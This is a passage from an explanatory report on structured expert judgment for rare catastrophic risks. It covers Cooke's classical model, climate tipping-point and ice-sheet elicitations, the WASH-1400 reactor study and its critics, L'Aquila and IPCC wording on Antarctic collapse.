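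The Sheffield framework, which Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield, is also meant to produce one distribution but does not require the engineers to agree. The engineers first make their judgments privately, then discuss their differences with a facilitator. Together they decide what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Such an observer might give each view of the erosion some weight, so the final distribution can be wide. But the published curve does not show how many engineers held each view.

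The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) uses discussion to clear up misunderstandings. Experts give private estimates, see everyone's answers without names, discuss them, and then give a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. An expert who still disagrees doesn't have to accept a group view, and the individual estimates remain available for publication.

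Earthquake specialists use a process named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published it in 1997 for judging hazards at nuclear sites. It is meant to represent the full range of technically defensible views. Specialists argue for rival models in workshops, and a team of evaluators gives each model a weighted branch on a "logic tree". A review panel checks whether the team has left out a defensible model. For the dam, one branch would include erosion and one would not, and the report could give the risk for each as well as the weighted average. This preserves the most information about the disagreement, but the fullest form of the process takes years and costs far more than a workshop.

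None of the four requires a test of whether the experts are good at judging probabilities.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, who complained that people invoke deep uncertainty to avoid giving numbers, proposed such a test with two colleagues in 1988. In his "classical model", experts answer the questions the study is about and also a set of "seed questions" from their own field. The analysts know the answers to the seed questions, or will learn them soon, but the experts do not. One seed question in an earlier ice-sheet study asked how much mass Iceland's main glaciers had gained or lost in 2009/2010.

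An expert who gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divides the possible answers into four intervals. If her percentiles are right, the true values should fall into these intervals 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. The calibration score, which Colson and Cooke call "statistical accuracy", is the probability that an expert with correct percentiles would do at least as badly by bad luck. For N seed questions, it is:

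calibration score = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ s<sub>i</sub> ln(s<sub>i</sub>/p<sub>i</sub>))

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the expected share of true values in interval i, and s<sub>i</sub> is the actual share. χ² follows the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which approximates how large the mismatch gets by chance. Scores range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores information. The analysts take the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, and extend it by 10 per cent at each end. The information score measures how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than one spread evenly over that range:

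information score = Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln(p<sub>i</sub>/r<sub>i</sub>)

Here r<sub>i</sub> is interval i's share of the range's width. The analysts average this score over the seed questions and multiply the average by the calibration score. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions, each with a range of 0 to 100, and both always give 50 as their median. Expert B's ranges are half as wide as Expert A's.

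| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 30, 50, 70 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 80% | 20% |

Each expert should expect about one true value in ten to fall outside the 90 per cent range. Expert A's ranges missed two true values and Expert B's missed four. Expert B's answers are twice as informative, but this does not offset the lower calibration score. If Expert B's ranges had missed six values, three below and three above, the calibration score would have been about 0.002 and the weight less than 1 per cent.

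In real panels, experts' information scores usually differ by a factor of about three, but their calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. Analysts give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff, and they often choose the cutoff that gives the combined judgment the best score. With a cutoff, experts who want to maximise their weight over many questions do best by stating what they believe.

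### Performance weights against equal weights

Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and March 2015. Only 87 of the 320 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, the conventional threshold in statistical tests, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Reputation is a poor substitute for testing experts on seed questions, because their ratings of each other reflect experience and publications but not performance on those questions.

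In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts had calibration scores ranging from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. An equally weighted combination of their judgements scored 0.044, while a performance-weighted one scored 0.93 and relied on only two experts. The two combinations gave similar median losses, but the equally weighted ranges were 34 per cent wider on average. The researchers left the effect on wildlife viewing out of their total of $138.3 million a year because the experts were too uncertain about it. Readers need to know that this total excludes the least certain loss.

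The same seed questions set the weights and then tested them, so the scores of 0.044 and 0.93 are not a fair comparison. Cross-validation is a fairer test, because analysts set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. Robert Clemen first raised the issue with data that Cooke and Goossens (2008) had published in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*. He removed one question at a time and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

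Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 per cent chance of heads, another gives it 20 per cent, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50 per cent. If an analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert does better on the remaining nine tosses and gets four times the second's weight. The combined forecast then gives the removed tail only a 32 per cent chance. The same happens with every toss, because removing a result favours the expert who gave it the lower chance.

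Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) avoided relying on single questions by testing every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies. Performance weights did significantly better than equal weights, and their median was closer to the truth in 74 per cent of 75 million predictions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) applied the same approach to the 33 newer studies, focusing on splits that used 80 per cent of the questions to set the weights. Performance weights beat equal weights on the product of the two scores in 26 studies, a result with a probability of about 0.001 if the methods were equally good.

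On questions not used to set the weights, performance weighting had about twice the information score of equal weighting but only about 75 per cent of its calibration score. This trade-off suits a planner who needs a narrow central range, but it is less suitable for a report on tail risk, where a range that is too narrow can leave out the catastrophe. Cooke invented the method and helped write the largest recent test of it, so more checks by independent teams would be valuable.

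### Why the tests weaken in the tail

Seed questions need answers that the analysts can soon obtain, so they rarely concern unprecedented events. Experts who judge Iceland's glaciers well may have no special insight into the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which nobody has observed. Supporters of the classical model already reject general-knowledge questions, because success on them does not predict success in an expert's own field. Similarly, success on questions about ordinary years may not predict success on questions about catastrophic ones, even within the same field. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists well-calibrated expert estimates as hard to obtain for AI.

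Most studies also have too few seed questions to test small probabilities. Suppose an expert thinks the true value has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding a certain level, when the real chance is 1 in 100. If she makes the same error on 16 seed questions, there is an 85 per cent chance that no true value exceeds the level she gave for it. Analysts would need about 300 questions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one that does. The calibration score also counts only which interval a true value falls into, so it penalises an expert equally whether the value lies just above her 95th percentile or ten times higher.

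The 5th and 95th percentiles don't specify the shape of the tail, so the analysts have to assume one. In the standard procedure, they spread the last 5 per cent of the probability evenly between the expert's 95th percentile and the top of the extended range. Suppose Experts A and B now estimate the highest flood a dam will face this century.

| | 5th percentile | 50th percentile | 95th percentile |
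|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2 metres | 5 metres | 10 metres |
| Expert B | 4 metres | 5 metres | 7 metres |

The experts' percentiles run from 2 to 10 metres, and the analysts extend that range by 10 per cent, so it ends at 10.8 metres. With the experts weighted at 80 and 20 per cent, the combined chance of a flood above 10 metres is 4.2 per cent. The level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded is just under 10.8 metres, and the chance of anything higher than 10.8 metres is zero, though neither expert said so. If the analysts extended the range by 50 per cent, the 1 in 10,000 level would rise to about 14 metres. A report can therefore defend 4.2 per cent as roughly what the experts believe, but the 1 in 10,000 level comes almost entirely from the software setting for how far to extend the range.

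*Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet responses* fitted three curves to expert judgements and found that projected sea-level rise depended considerably on which curve was used, particularly in the tail.

A panel that needs a probability near 1 in 10,000 can ask experts for it directly or break the event into steps with larger probabilities. The panel cannot use seed questions to confirm the answers, but if it breaks the event into steps, readers can at least examine the reasoning behind each one.

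### Five climate tipping points

Kriegler and colleagues chose imprecise probabilities because the evidence on abrupt climate change was so poor. Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 experts completed their computer questionnaire, and 43 of them gave probabilities. The analysis covered five events:

- a near-shutdown of the Atlantic's overturning circulation
- the loss of almost all of Greenland's ice
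- the break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet
- the dieback of the Amazon rainforest
- a lasting shift toward El Niño conditions in the Pacific

Ice sheets take centuries to melt, so the experts judged whether warming by 2200 would start each event or make it inevitable. They did this for three ranges of warming relative to 2000.

A third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1, and several covered nearly all of it. Experts could set a high upper limit to express concern and a lower limit of zero to express doubt. They set the lower limit at zero in 71 per cent of cases for low warming, 33 per cent for medium and 10 per cent for high.

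Kriegler and colleagues then calculated the lowest defensible probability that at least one of the five events would be triggered. For each event, they used only the experts who rated their knowledge of it at least as highly as their knowledge of the other events they assessed, with a looser rule for related pairs such as the two ice sheets. They also accounted for the experts' view that one event could make another more or less likely. They had no seed questions for weighting the experts, so they calculated the probability once with equal weights and once with whichever weights, between zero and double the equal share, made it lowest.

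| Warming above the level in 2000 | Lower limit, equal weights | Lower limit, varying weights |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2°C | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 to 4°C | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Above 4°C | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The upper limit was close to 1 in every case except low warming with equal weights, where it was 0.86. The range for medium warming is therefore 16 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, and quoting "16 per cent" alone would present a lower limit as an estimate. The lower limits are still informative. Kriegler and colleagues concluded that the experts' uncertainty about these events did not mean they considered the events remote, and that some economic models of climate damage had given catastrophes much lower probabilities.

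The lower limits depend on who answered. Participation was voluntary, so worried scientists may have been more likely to take part. Of the 22 experts who considered the Atlantic circulation, four thought giving a probability was inappropriate, and one of the reasons was that the event was remote. If experts who consider an event remote give no number, the average of the others is too high. The combined probability of "at least one" event also does not distinguish between a shift in El Niño and the melting of Greenland, which would have very different consequences, so planners need the results for each event as well.

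*Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* uses a computer model to calculate a similar probability for four of the five systems. It runs the model with 11,000 combinations of uncertain values and reports the percentage of runs in which at least one system tips. The result is a single number instead of a range, but it depends on which values the researchers allowed and how they sampled them.

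### Ice sheets and sea level

Bamber and colleagues used the classical model to get a full probability distribution. In 2018, they held two-day workshops in Washington and near London, with 22 experts in total. Nine others had declined or could not attend. The experts discussed the questions together and then answered privately, which took about six to eight hours. They estimated snowfall, surface melting and the flow of ice into the sea for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, at four dates and under two temperature paths, one reaching 2°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 and the other 5°C.

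The experts also judged how likely extremes were to occur together. For example, they estimated how likely surface melting in Greenland was to exceed its 95th percentile if ice flow had exceeded its own. If three quantities are independent, the chance that all of them exceed their 95th percentiles is 1 in 8,000, but if they always move together, it is 1 in 20. For 2300 on the hotter path, the 95th percentile of total ice loss was equivalent to 8.2 metres of sea-level rise if the three ice sheets were independent, and 9.7 metres with the links the experts described. Ordinary correlations can miss such links because they mostly reflect how quantities behave in the middle of their ranges.

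Sixteen seed questions determined the weights. The best-scoring combination would have used only two experts, but Bamber and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.01, which kept eight, so that both workshops were represented. They then added model projections for the other causes of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of warmer water.

| Rise from 2000 to 2100 | Median | 17th to 83rd percentile | 5th to 95th percentile | 1st to 99th percentile |
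|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C path | 69 cm | 49–98 cm | 36–126 cm | 21–163 cm |
| 5°C path | 111 cm | 79–174 cm | 62–238 cm | 43–329 cm |

On the hotter path, 2 metres lies between the 83rd and 95th percentiles, so the chance of exceeding it is between 5 and 17 per cent. On the cooler path, the chance is below 1 per cent. These figures are far more informative for a coastal planner than "cannot be ruled out". The IPCC later drew on the study for its high-end projections. The last column of the table is less trustworthy than the others. The experts never gave a 1st or 99th percentile for the ice sheets, so those limits partly reflect how the analysts filled in the tails.

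The experts' ranges were wider than those from a similar exercise in 2012, even though scientists had learned a great deal about ice sheets in the meantime. Bamber and colleagues call this "negative learning". Researchers had drawn attention to processes that could speed up ice loss, including the collapse of tall ice cliffs, but could not yet say how much they mattered. A wider range than in the previous report therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a panel did worse work, but the panel should explain which discovery widened it.

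### When the average hides two camps

Pooling expert estimates can hide disagreement that readers need to know about. Suppose five engineers think erosion is under way and put the yearly chance of dam failure at 1 in 50, while five think it is not and put the chance at 1 in 10,000. The average is about 1 in 100 and the geometric mean, another common way to pool probabilities, is about 1 in 700, but no engineer believes either figure. The median is also about 1 in 100, but if one engineer changes sides, it jumps to 1 in 50 or 1 in 10,000.

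For a quantity such as sea level, the result depends on whether analysts average the experts' percentiles or their probability curves. Suppose one expert is 90 per cent sure of a rise between 0.2 and 0.4 metres, and another is 90 per cent sure of 1.8 to 2.0 metres. Averaging their percentiles gives 1.0 to 1.2 metres, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the curves gives one peak near 0.3 metres and another near 1.9, so readers can see the disagreement if the report prints the curve and not just its median. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) examined such rules in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, a reply to critics of the 2012 exercise. In 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined in 2017, averaged percentiles scored below 0.05 on calibration. When experts disagree this much, a wide range is correct, though some researchers still favour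 averaging percentiles because it avoids very wide combined ranges.

Performance weights can hide a split among experts even more completely. In 15 of the 33 studies, the version with one fixed weight per expert gave all the weight to a single person. That may give the best score on the seed questions, but if that person belongs to one of two camps, the result leaves out the other camp's view.

Kriegler and colleagues found that experts split into two groups over El Niño. Two experts pointed to comparisons of climate models that showed no consistent trend. Others relied on the models that best reproduce today's tropical Pacific, and some of those models showed a shift toward El Niño conditions. The article prints each expert's range anonymously beside the pooled ranges, so readers can see the disagreement and find out what caused it.

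Bamber and colleagues asked their experts what had caused the recent acceleration of ice loss in West Antarctica. Seven thought it was largely natural variation, seven thought external causes such as warming mattered more, and eight thought the two mattered equally. The pooled projection for West Antarctica does not show this split. An expert who blames warming has more reason to expect the loss to continue, so separate projections for the three groups would show how much of the upper tail depends on this disagreement. Only eight experts were given weight in the pooled projection, so the groups would be very small, and the report would have to present the results as a rough guide to the effect of the disagreement, not as precise estimates.

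Panels can often find the source of a disagreement by asking for conditional probabilities. The dam panel could ask each engineer how likely failure is if erosion is under way, how likely it is if not, and how likely erosion is. All ten might agree that the chance of failure is 1 in 50 with erosion and 1 in 10,000 without it, and disagree only about how likely erosion is. The report should then give these two figures, the number of engineers on each side, their reasons, and the inspection that could show whether erosion is under way. If a cost-benefit calculation needs a single number, the panel can add the average, with the weights it used and the results under other reasonable weights.

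## Risk estimates later tested by events

Experts can estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened by breaking it into steps. Nuclear engineers made the best-known attempt in the early 1970s, and reactors have since run long enough to provide a partial check on their estimate.

Earlier estimates had little analysis behind them. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around 1 in a million for each year a reactor runs. The Commission added that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

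### Event trees and fault trees

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it. His team used diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safety system and works backwards to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. The team had data on how often pumps and valves failed, so it could calculate a failure probability for a whole system that had never failed.

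A simplified example shows the method and its main weakness, which is its sensitivity to failures with a shared cause. Suppose a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. Either of two emergency pumps can then cool the reactor, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000, and a burst pipe leads to a melted core once in 10 million reactor-years. But if one in ten pump failures has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a fire in a shared cable duct, the core melts about once in a million reactor-years. That is about ten times as often, although each pump still fails 1 time in 100.

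Rasmussen's team combined the probabilities of the paths it had identified and estimated a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor-year. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. The team calculated that the most likely melt would kill nobody outside the plant, and that the worst, with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year, would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards.

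The executive summary compared these results with other dangers in the United States.

| Event | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane crash | once in 2 years | once in 2,000 years |
| Hurricane | once in 5 years | once in 25 years |
| Earthquake | once in 20 years | once in 50 years |
| Meteorite impact | once in 100,000 years | once in 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at one of 100 reactors | once in 100,000 years | once in 1,000,000 years |

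The table presents all its figures in the same way, although those for hurricanes come from historical records and those for reactors and meteorites are calculated. It counts only deaths soon after the accident, and the summary discusses later cancers separately. The reactor figures are also so small that the chance of a flaw in the argument behind them could easily be larger.

In notes under the charts, the team said the probabilities were uncertain by a factor of 5 in either direction. It admitted that it could not prove it had found every important path, but thought it unlikely that it had missed one that would significantly change the total. In a later history, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the summary had presented its low probabilities with a confidence that hid their uncertainty.

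### The Lewis review

After complaints from Congress about the study, and especially its summary, the Commission appointed a review group in 1977 that included critics and defenders. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure, however, that the error bounds were "greatly understated".

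The reviewers had found errors in both directions and could not tell which were larger. The study did not account for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, as they had during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, so it may have overstated the risk. But it handled shared causes of failure poorly, and the reviewers doubted its conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added almost nothing to the total. The team had studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty this added.

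Lewis and colleagues criticised the estimate of how often three neighbouring control rods, which operators insert to stop the nuclear reaction, would fail together. One rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in a trillion. If 1 per cent of rod failures involve all three, the figure is 1 in a million. Rasmussen's team had no good way to choose between these models, so it multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion. The ordinary average would have been about 1 in 2 million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind", and recommended that analysts in such cases publish bounds instead of a single number.

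They also considered whether the team had overlooked important accidents. Nobody can list every path to an accident in a machine as complex as a reactor, so analysts have to show that the missing paths add little to the total risk. In the three years since the study, nobody had found a new path that would double that total, but some of the group had "a nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, questioned whether the method could ever justify high confidence in a figure well below the limit set by operating experience. The method depends on analysts being able to identify most failures in advance, and Jackson and colleagues consider it a poor fit for AI systems.

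Some of the industry's analysts thought the estimate was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were 13 times too small. People who disagreed about whether the estimate was too high or too low therefore agreed that the published range was too narrow. Harold Lewis agreed in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme by The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the findings might be right but that no one could measure whether they were.

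### The regulator's response and Three Mile Island

On 18 January 1979, the Commission's chairman sent Congress a new policy statement (Hendrie, 1979). The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still wanted staff to use the method more widely, for example to rank accident paths or compare designs. Staff could send out the study only with the review and the new statement attached. If they used its overall results to compare nuclear power with other dangers, they had to mention the wide uncertainty and the difficulty of trusting estimates far lower than experience could confirm.

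On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, but little radioactivity escaped.

The study's analysis of causes was more useful than its comparison with meteorites. It identified small leaks and human errors as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the Commission's priorities did not adequately reflect this finding. A report can therefore rank dangers usefully even when its estimate of the total risk is unreliable.

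The accident did not refute the estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, but it made a rate of 1 in 1,000 much more credible by comparison. American power reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years by then. If we take 500 as a round figure, the chance of at least one core melt was 2.5 per cent under the study's estimate and 12 per cent at the top of its error range. An analyst who had considered 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 1,000 equally plausible before the accident should have given the higher rate a probability of 94 per cent afterwards.

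The two main investigations of Three Mile Island recommended that the Commission use probabilistic analysis more, alongside its traditional methods.

### How NUREG-1150 displayed uncertainty

In 1990, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final version of NUREG-1150, a study of five American nuclear plants. The Commission says one of the study's aims was to answer criticism of how the 1975 study had treated uncertainty. Panels of specialists gave probability distributions for the questions likely to matter most. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* says this process made possible the comprehensive uncertainty analysis that the earlier study lacked.

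The main chart in *Perspectives and Uses*, the part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's NUREG-1150 that compares the plants, shows a bar for each plant from the 5th to the 95th percentile, with the mean and median marked. The 95th percentile is 10 to 100 times the 5th. A note under the chart advises caution with any core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, partly because the analysts may have left events out. Anyone who copies the figures is likely to copy the note too, as with the red warning that Kent's staff printed across their tables.

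The median risk estimate for the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi was around 1 in a million per reactor-year. This figure is incomplete on its own, because the 95th percentile was above 1 in 100,000 and the study left out some types of accident. Among other things, the analysts did not measure the risk from sabotage, some kinds of human error, and differences in how seriously managers took safety. Even the 95th percentile was therefore not an upper limit on the real risk.

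The analysts had two sets of earthquake estimates, one from a government laboratory and one from an industry research institute. The Commission considered both methods sound and reported their results separately, so readers could see how much the results depended on the choice of method.

The new study also included seal failures in the pumps that circulate cooling water, a type of failure that the 1975 team had not fully recognised. Including these failures helped raise the estimated frequency of small leaks at the Surry plant in Virginia tenfold. The plant's estimated risk of core damage still fell, partly because its owner had connected the safety systems of its two reactors so that each could support the other. The lower figure therefore does not show that the 1975 estimate was too high for the plant as it was then.

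### The accident record since 1979

Power reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about a quarter of them in the United States. Accidents have destroyed or badly damaged the cores of five reactors: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The observed rate depends on which reactors and accidents one counts.

| What counts | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
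|---|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents in the United States | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Severe accidents worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors in those accidents worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same five reactors, plus three earlier or smaller cases of melted fuel | 8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

The three additional cases are the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966 and two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980. In each, a small part of the fuel melted. These cases are relevant to estimates of how often reactor cooling fails, but not to estimates of how often an accident forces people to leave their homes.

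Whether the 1975 estimate looks wrong also depends on how melts are counted. If the risk were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of melts in 20,000 reactor-years would be one, with an 8 per cent chance of three or more and a 0.4 per cent chance of five or more. But these calculations assume that melts are independent. The same tsunami knocked out the cooling of all three Fukushima reactors that melted, so treating them as separate evidence exaggerates the case against the estimate.

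The worldwide record is also not a fair test, because Rasmussen's team assessed only American water-cooled reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. For the United States alone, the estimate implies a 22 per cent chance of at least one meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years, so one meltdown is unsurprising. But the American record can't confirm the estimate either, because one meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

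The rate also depends on when it is calculated. Just after Three Mile Island, the American rate was about 1 in 500, ten times what it is now. People tend to calculate such rates right after an accident, when they are highest. A count over several decades avoids this problem, but it combines data from before and after owners made their plants safer.

Near misses provide more data than core melts. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, describes a 1982 study in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission screened 19,400 reports of incidents between 1969 and 1979. The Commission found 169 that could have started a core-damage accident and considered 52 of these significant. It ranked Three Mile Island first and the Browns Ferry fire second. If an incident had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a core melt, analysts can count it as a hundredth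 of a melt. But they have to estimate that chance with a model, so the result is not independent of the methods it is meant to check.

### Reassurance at L'Aquila

In early 2009, a long series of small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila in central Italy. Such a series makes a large earthquake more likely, but the chance usually remains small. Suppose, for illustration, that it raised the chance for the coming week from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. An official could truthfully say that the danger was 100 times higher than usual, or that there was a 99.9 per cent chance of no large earthquake that week. Residents need both figures to decide whether to sleep outdoors after a strong tremor.

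On 31 March 2009, scientists and civil protection officials met in L'Aquila, Italy, to discuss recent tremors there. A senior official told a television interviewer that there was no danger because the small earthquakes were releasing energy. Six days later, a large earthquake killed about 300 people. Relatives of some victims later testified that official reassurance had persuaded their families to stay indoors. In 2012, a court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter. Two years later, an appeal court acquitted the scientists and reduced the official's sentence.

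The reassurance was wrong because small earthquakes do not use up the energy of a coming large one, so the tremors were no reason to expect safety. People could have checked this on the day, and the statement would have been just as mistaken if no large earthquake had followed. The earthquake does not show that a low estimate of the risk was wrong, since events with a chance of 1 in 1,000 sometimes happen.

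### Two entries for pandemics in the UK register

Before 2020, the UK's National Risk Register had one entry for pandemic influenza and another for new infectious diseases. The influenza entry described illness across much of the population. The other described an outbreak with far fewer deaths, closer in size to that of SARS, a respiratory disease that health authorities contained in 2003. Neither entry described a new disease spreading on the scale of the influenza scenario, as Covid-19 did.

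The entries could have been scored reasonably but divided badly. Nothing known before 2020 implied that only influenza could cause a severe pandemic. A scenario for any fast-spreading respiratory virus would have covered influenza and other such viruses, and led planners to ask what they would do without a vaccine or an effective drug.

### Judging an estimate after the event

The pandemic revealed a gap in the register but did not show whether its likelihood scores were too low. A single event proves that an outcome is possible, so it can expose a missing scenario or refute a claim that something cannot happen, but it is much weaker evidence about how often the outcome occurs. Even an outcome worse than the register's "reasonable worst case" does not by itself prove a mistake, since that case was never an upper limit.

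Hindsight also makes warning signs look clearer than they were. After an earthquake, people remember the tremors that came before it and forget similar tremors elsewhere that led to nothing. It is fairer to judge an estimate by what the experts knew when they wrote, which possibilities they had reason to include, and whether their stated range reflected the disagreement among them. The Lewis review met this standard because it found the error bounds too narrow before any accident had tested them.

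Collections of famous failures are also a biased sample. Suppose 100 expert panels each correctly give a different disaster a 1 per cent chance. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the disasters happens. If one does, the report that covered it may become a standard example of bad forecasting even though its estimate was right, and few people will study the other reports. To test how well officials judge small risks of a large earthquake, researchers would need to collect their statements about many series of tremors, including those that were not followed by a large earthquake.

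## The Antarctic ice sheet in sea-level reports

Since 1990, seven IPCC reports have described a poorly understood danger that part of the Antarctic ice sheet will break up quickly and raise sea level far above the expected range. Each time, the IPCC had to decide what to tell coastal planners about the chance of this happening. No such collapse has happened since, so nobody can yet check whether the IPCC judged the chance correctly. But researchers can compare the wording across reports and trace how planners used it.

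### How the ice could retreat quickly

Between 1900 and 2018, the sea rose mainly because seawater expanded as it warmed and mountain glaciers melted. The polar ice sheets contributed about 29 per cent of the rise, but they account for much more of the disagreement about future rise. Most of the concern is about West Antarctica, where the bulk of the ice rests on rock below sea level. The ice flows outward until it is thin enough to float, then continues as a shelf. A melting shelf barely raises the sea, because it is already afloat. But shelves press against islands and the sides of bays, which slows the ice behind them.

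In many places, the rock under the ice slopes downward toward the interior. If warm seawater melts the ice at the grounding line, where it begins to float, the line moves inland to thicker ice. Thicker ice flows into the sea faster, so the line moves further inland. Glaciologists call this marine ice sheet instability. Once it starts, it could continue without further warming until the line reaches rising ground or a narrow passage that holds the ice back.

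Another process, marine ice cliff instability, could begin when an ice shelf breaks up, for example because meltwater runs into its cracks and forces them open. This can leave a bare ice cliff at the water's edge. Ice is too weak to support a very tall cliff, so the front may collapse and expose an even taller cliff behind it.

Glaciologists don't agree on whether cliffs would collapse in this way across a whole region, or on how to model it. For very high emissions, the one Antarctic model that the IPCC used to represent cliff collapse gives a total sea-level rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres by 2300, while the IPCC's other methods give 1.7 to 6.3 metres. Kopp and colleagues cite several studies from 2021 and 2022 on the dispute. Tanja Schlemm and colleagues found that the jumble of icebergs and sea ice in front of a cliff can help stabilise it. Jeremy Bassis and colleagues found that the start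 of a collapse depends on how fast the ice flows and how sharply its thickness changes. These results suggest that a tall cliff is not enough on its own to cause a runaway retreat, but they do not rule one out.

Climate and ice models also disagree on whether Antarctica as a whole will gain or lose ice this century, since warmer air can bring more snow. *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026), the report of a workshop held by the IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme, notes that satellite measurements of ice sheets go back only to the 1990s. Current climate models also leave out how ice sheets and ocean circulation affect each other.

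### From "unlikely" to "cannot be ruled out"

Scientists described the problem accurately before the IPCC existed. In 1978, the glaciologist John Mercer warned of a "threat of disaster" from West Antarctica, and wrote that nobody could know whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic. Four years later, Vivien Gornitz and colleagues estimated that the sea rises about 16 centimetres for each degree of warming, with a delay of 18 years. They separately warned that a rapid break-up of the ice sheet, which their formula did not cover, was "not inconceivable".

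The first three IPCC reports replaced that warning with a low probability. The table summarises the wording that Kopp and colleagues collected from each report.

| Report | What the authors wrote about rapid Antarctic ice loss | How they treated it in the projections |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | "Unlikely" within the next century | Left out |
| 1995 | Not ruled out, but the likelihood is low | Left out |
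| 2001 | "Very unlikely" during the 21st century | Left out |
| 2007 | Nobody can assess the likelihood | Showed an illustrative amount for faster ice flow, but did not add it to the totals |
| 2013 | A collapse, if it began, would add no more than "several tenths of a meter" by 2100 (medium confidence) | Added a caveat to the main tables |
| 2019 | Could raise the sea above the likely range (low confidence); "deep uncertainty" after 2100 | Showed alternative estimates as separate bars in some figures |
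| 2021 | A total rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, or 5 metres by 2150, "cannot be ruled out" (low confidence) | Gave separate low-confidence projections beside the main ones |

The 1995 chapter said that too little was known about what would trigger a collapse to quantify the risk well, and in the next sentence called the likelihood of a major sea-level rise from a collapse "low". There may have been good reasons for this judgement, but not knowing what would trigger a collapse is no reason to consider such a rise unlikely.

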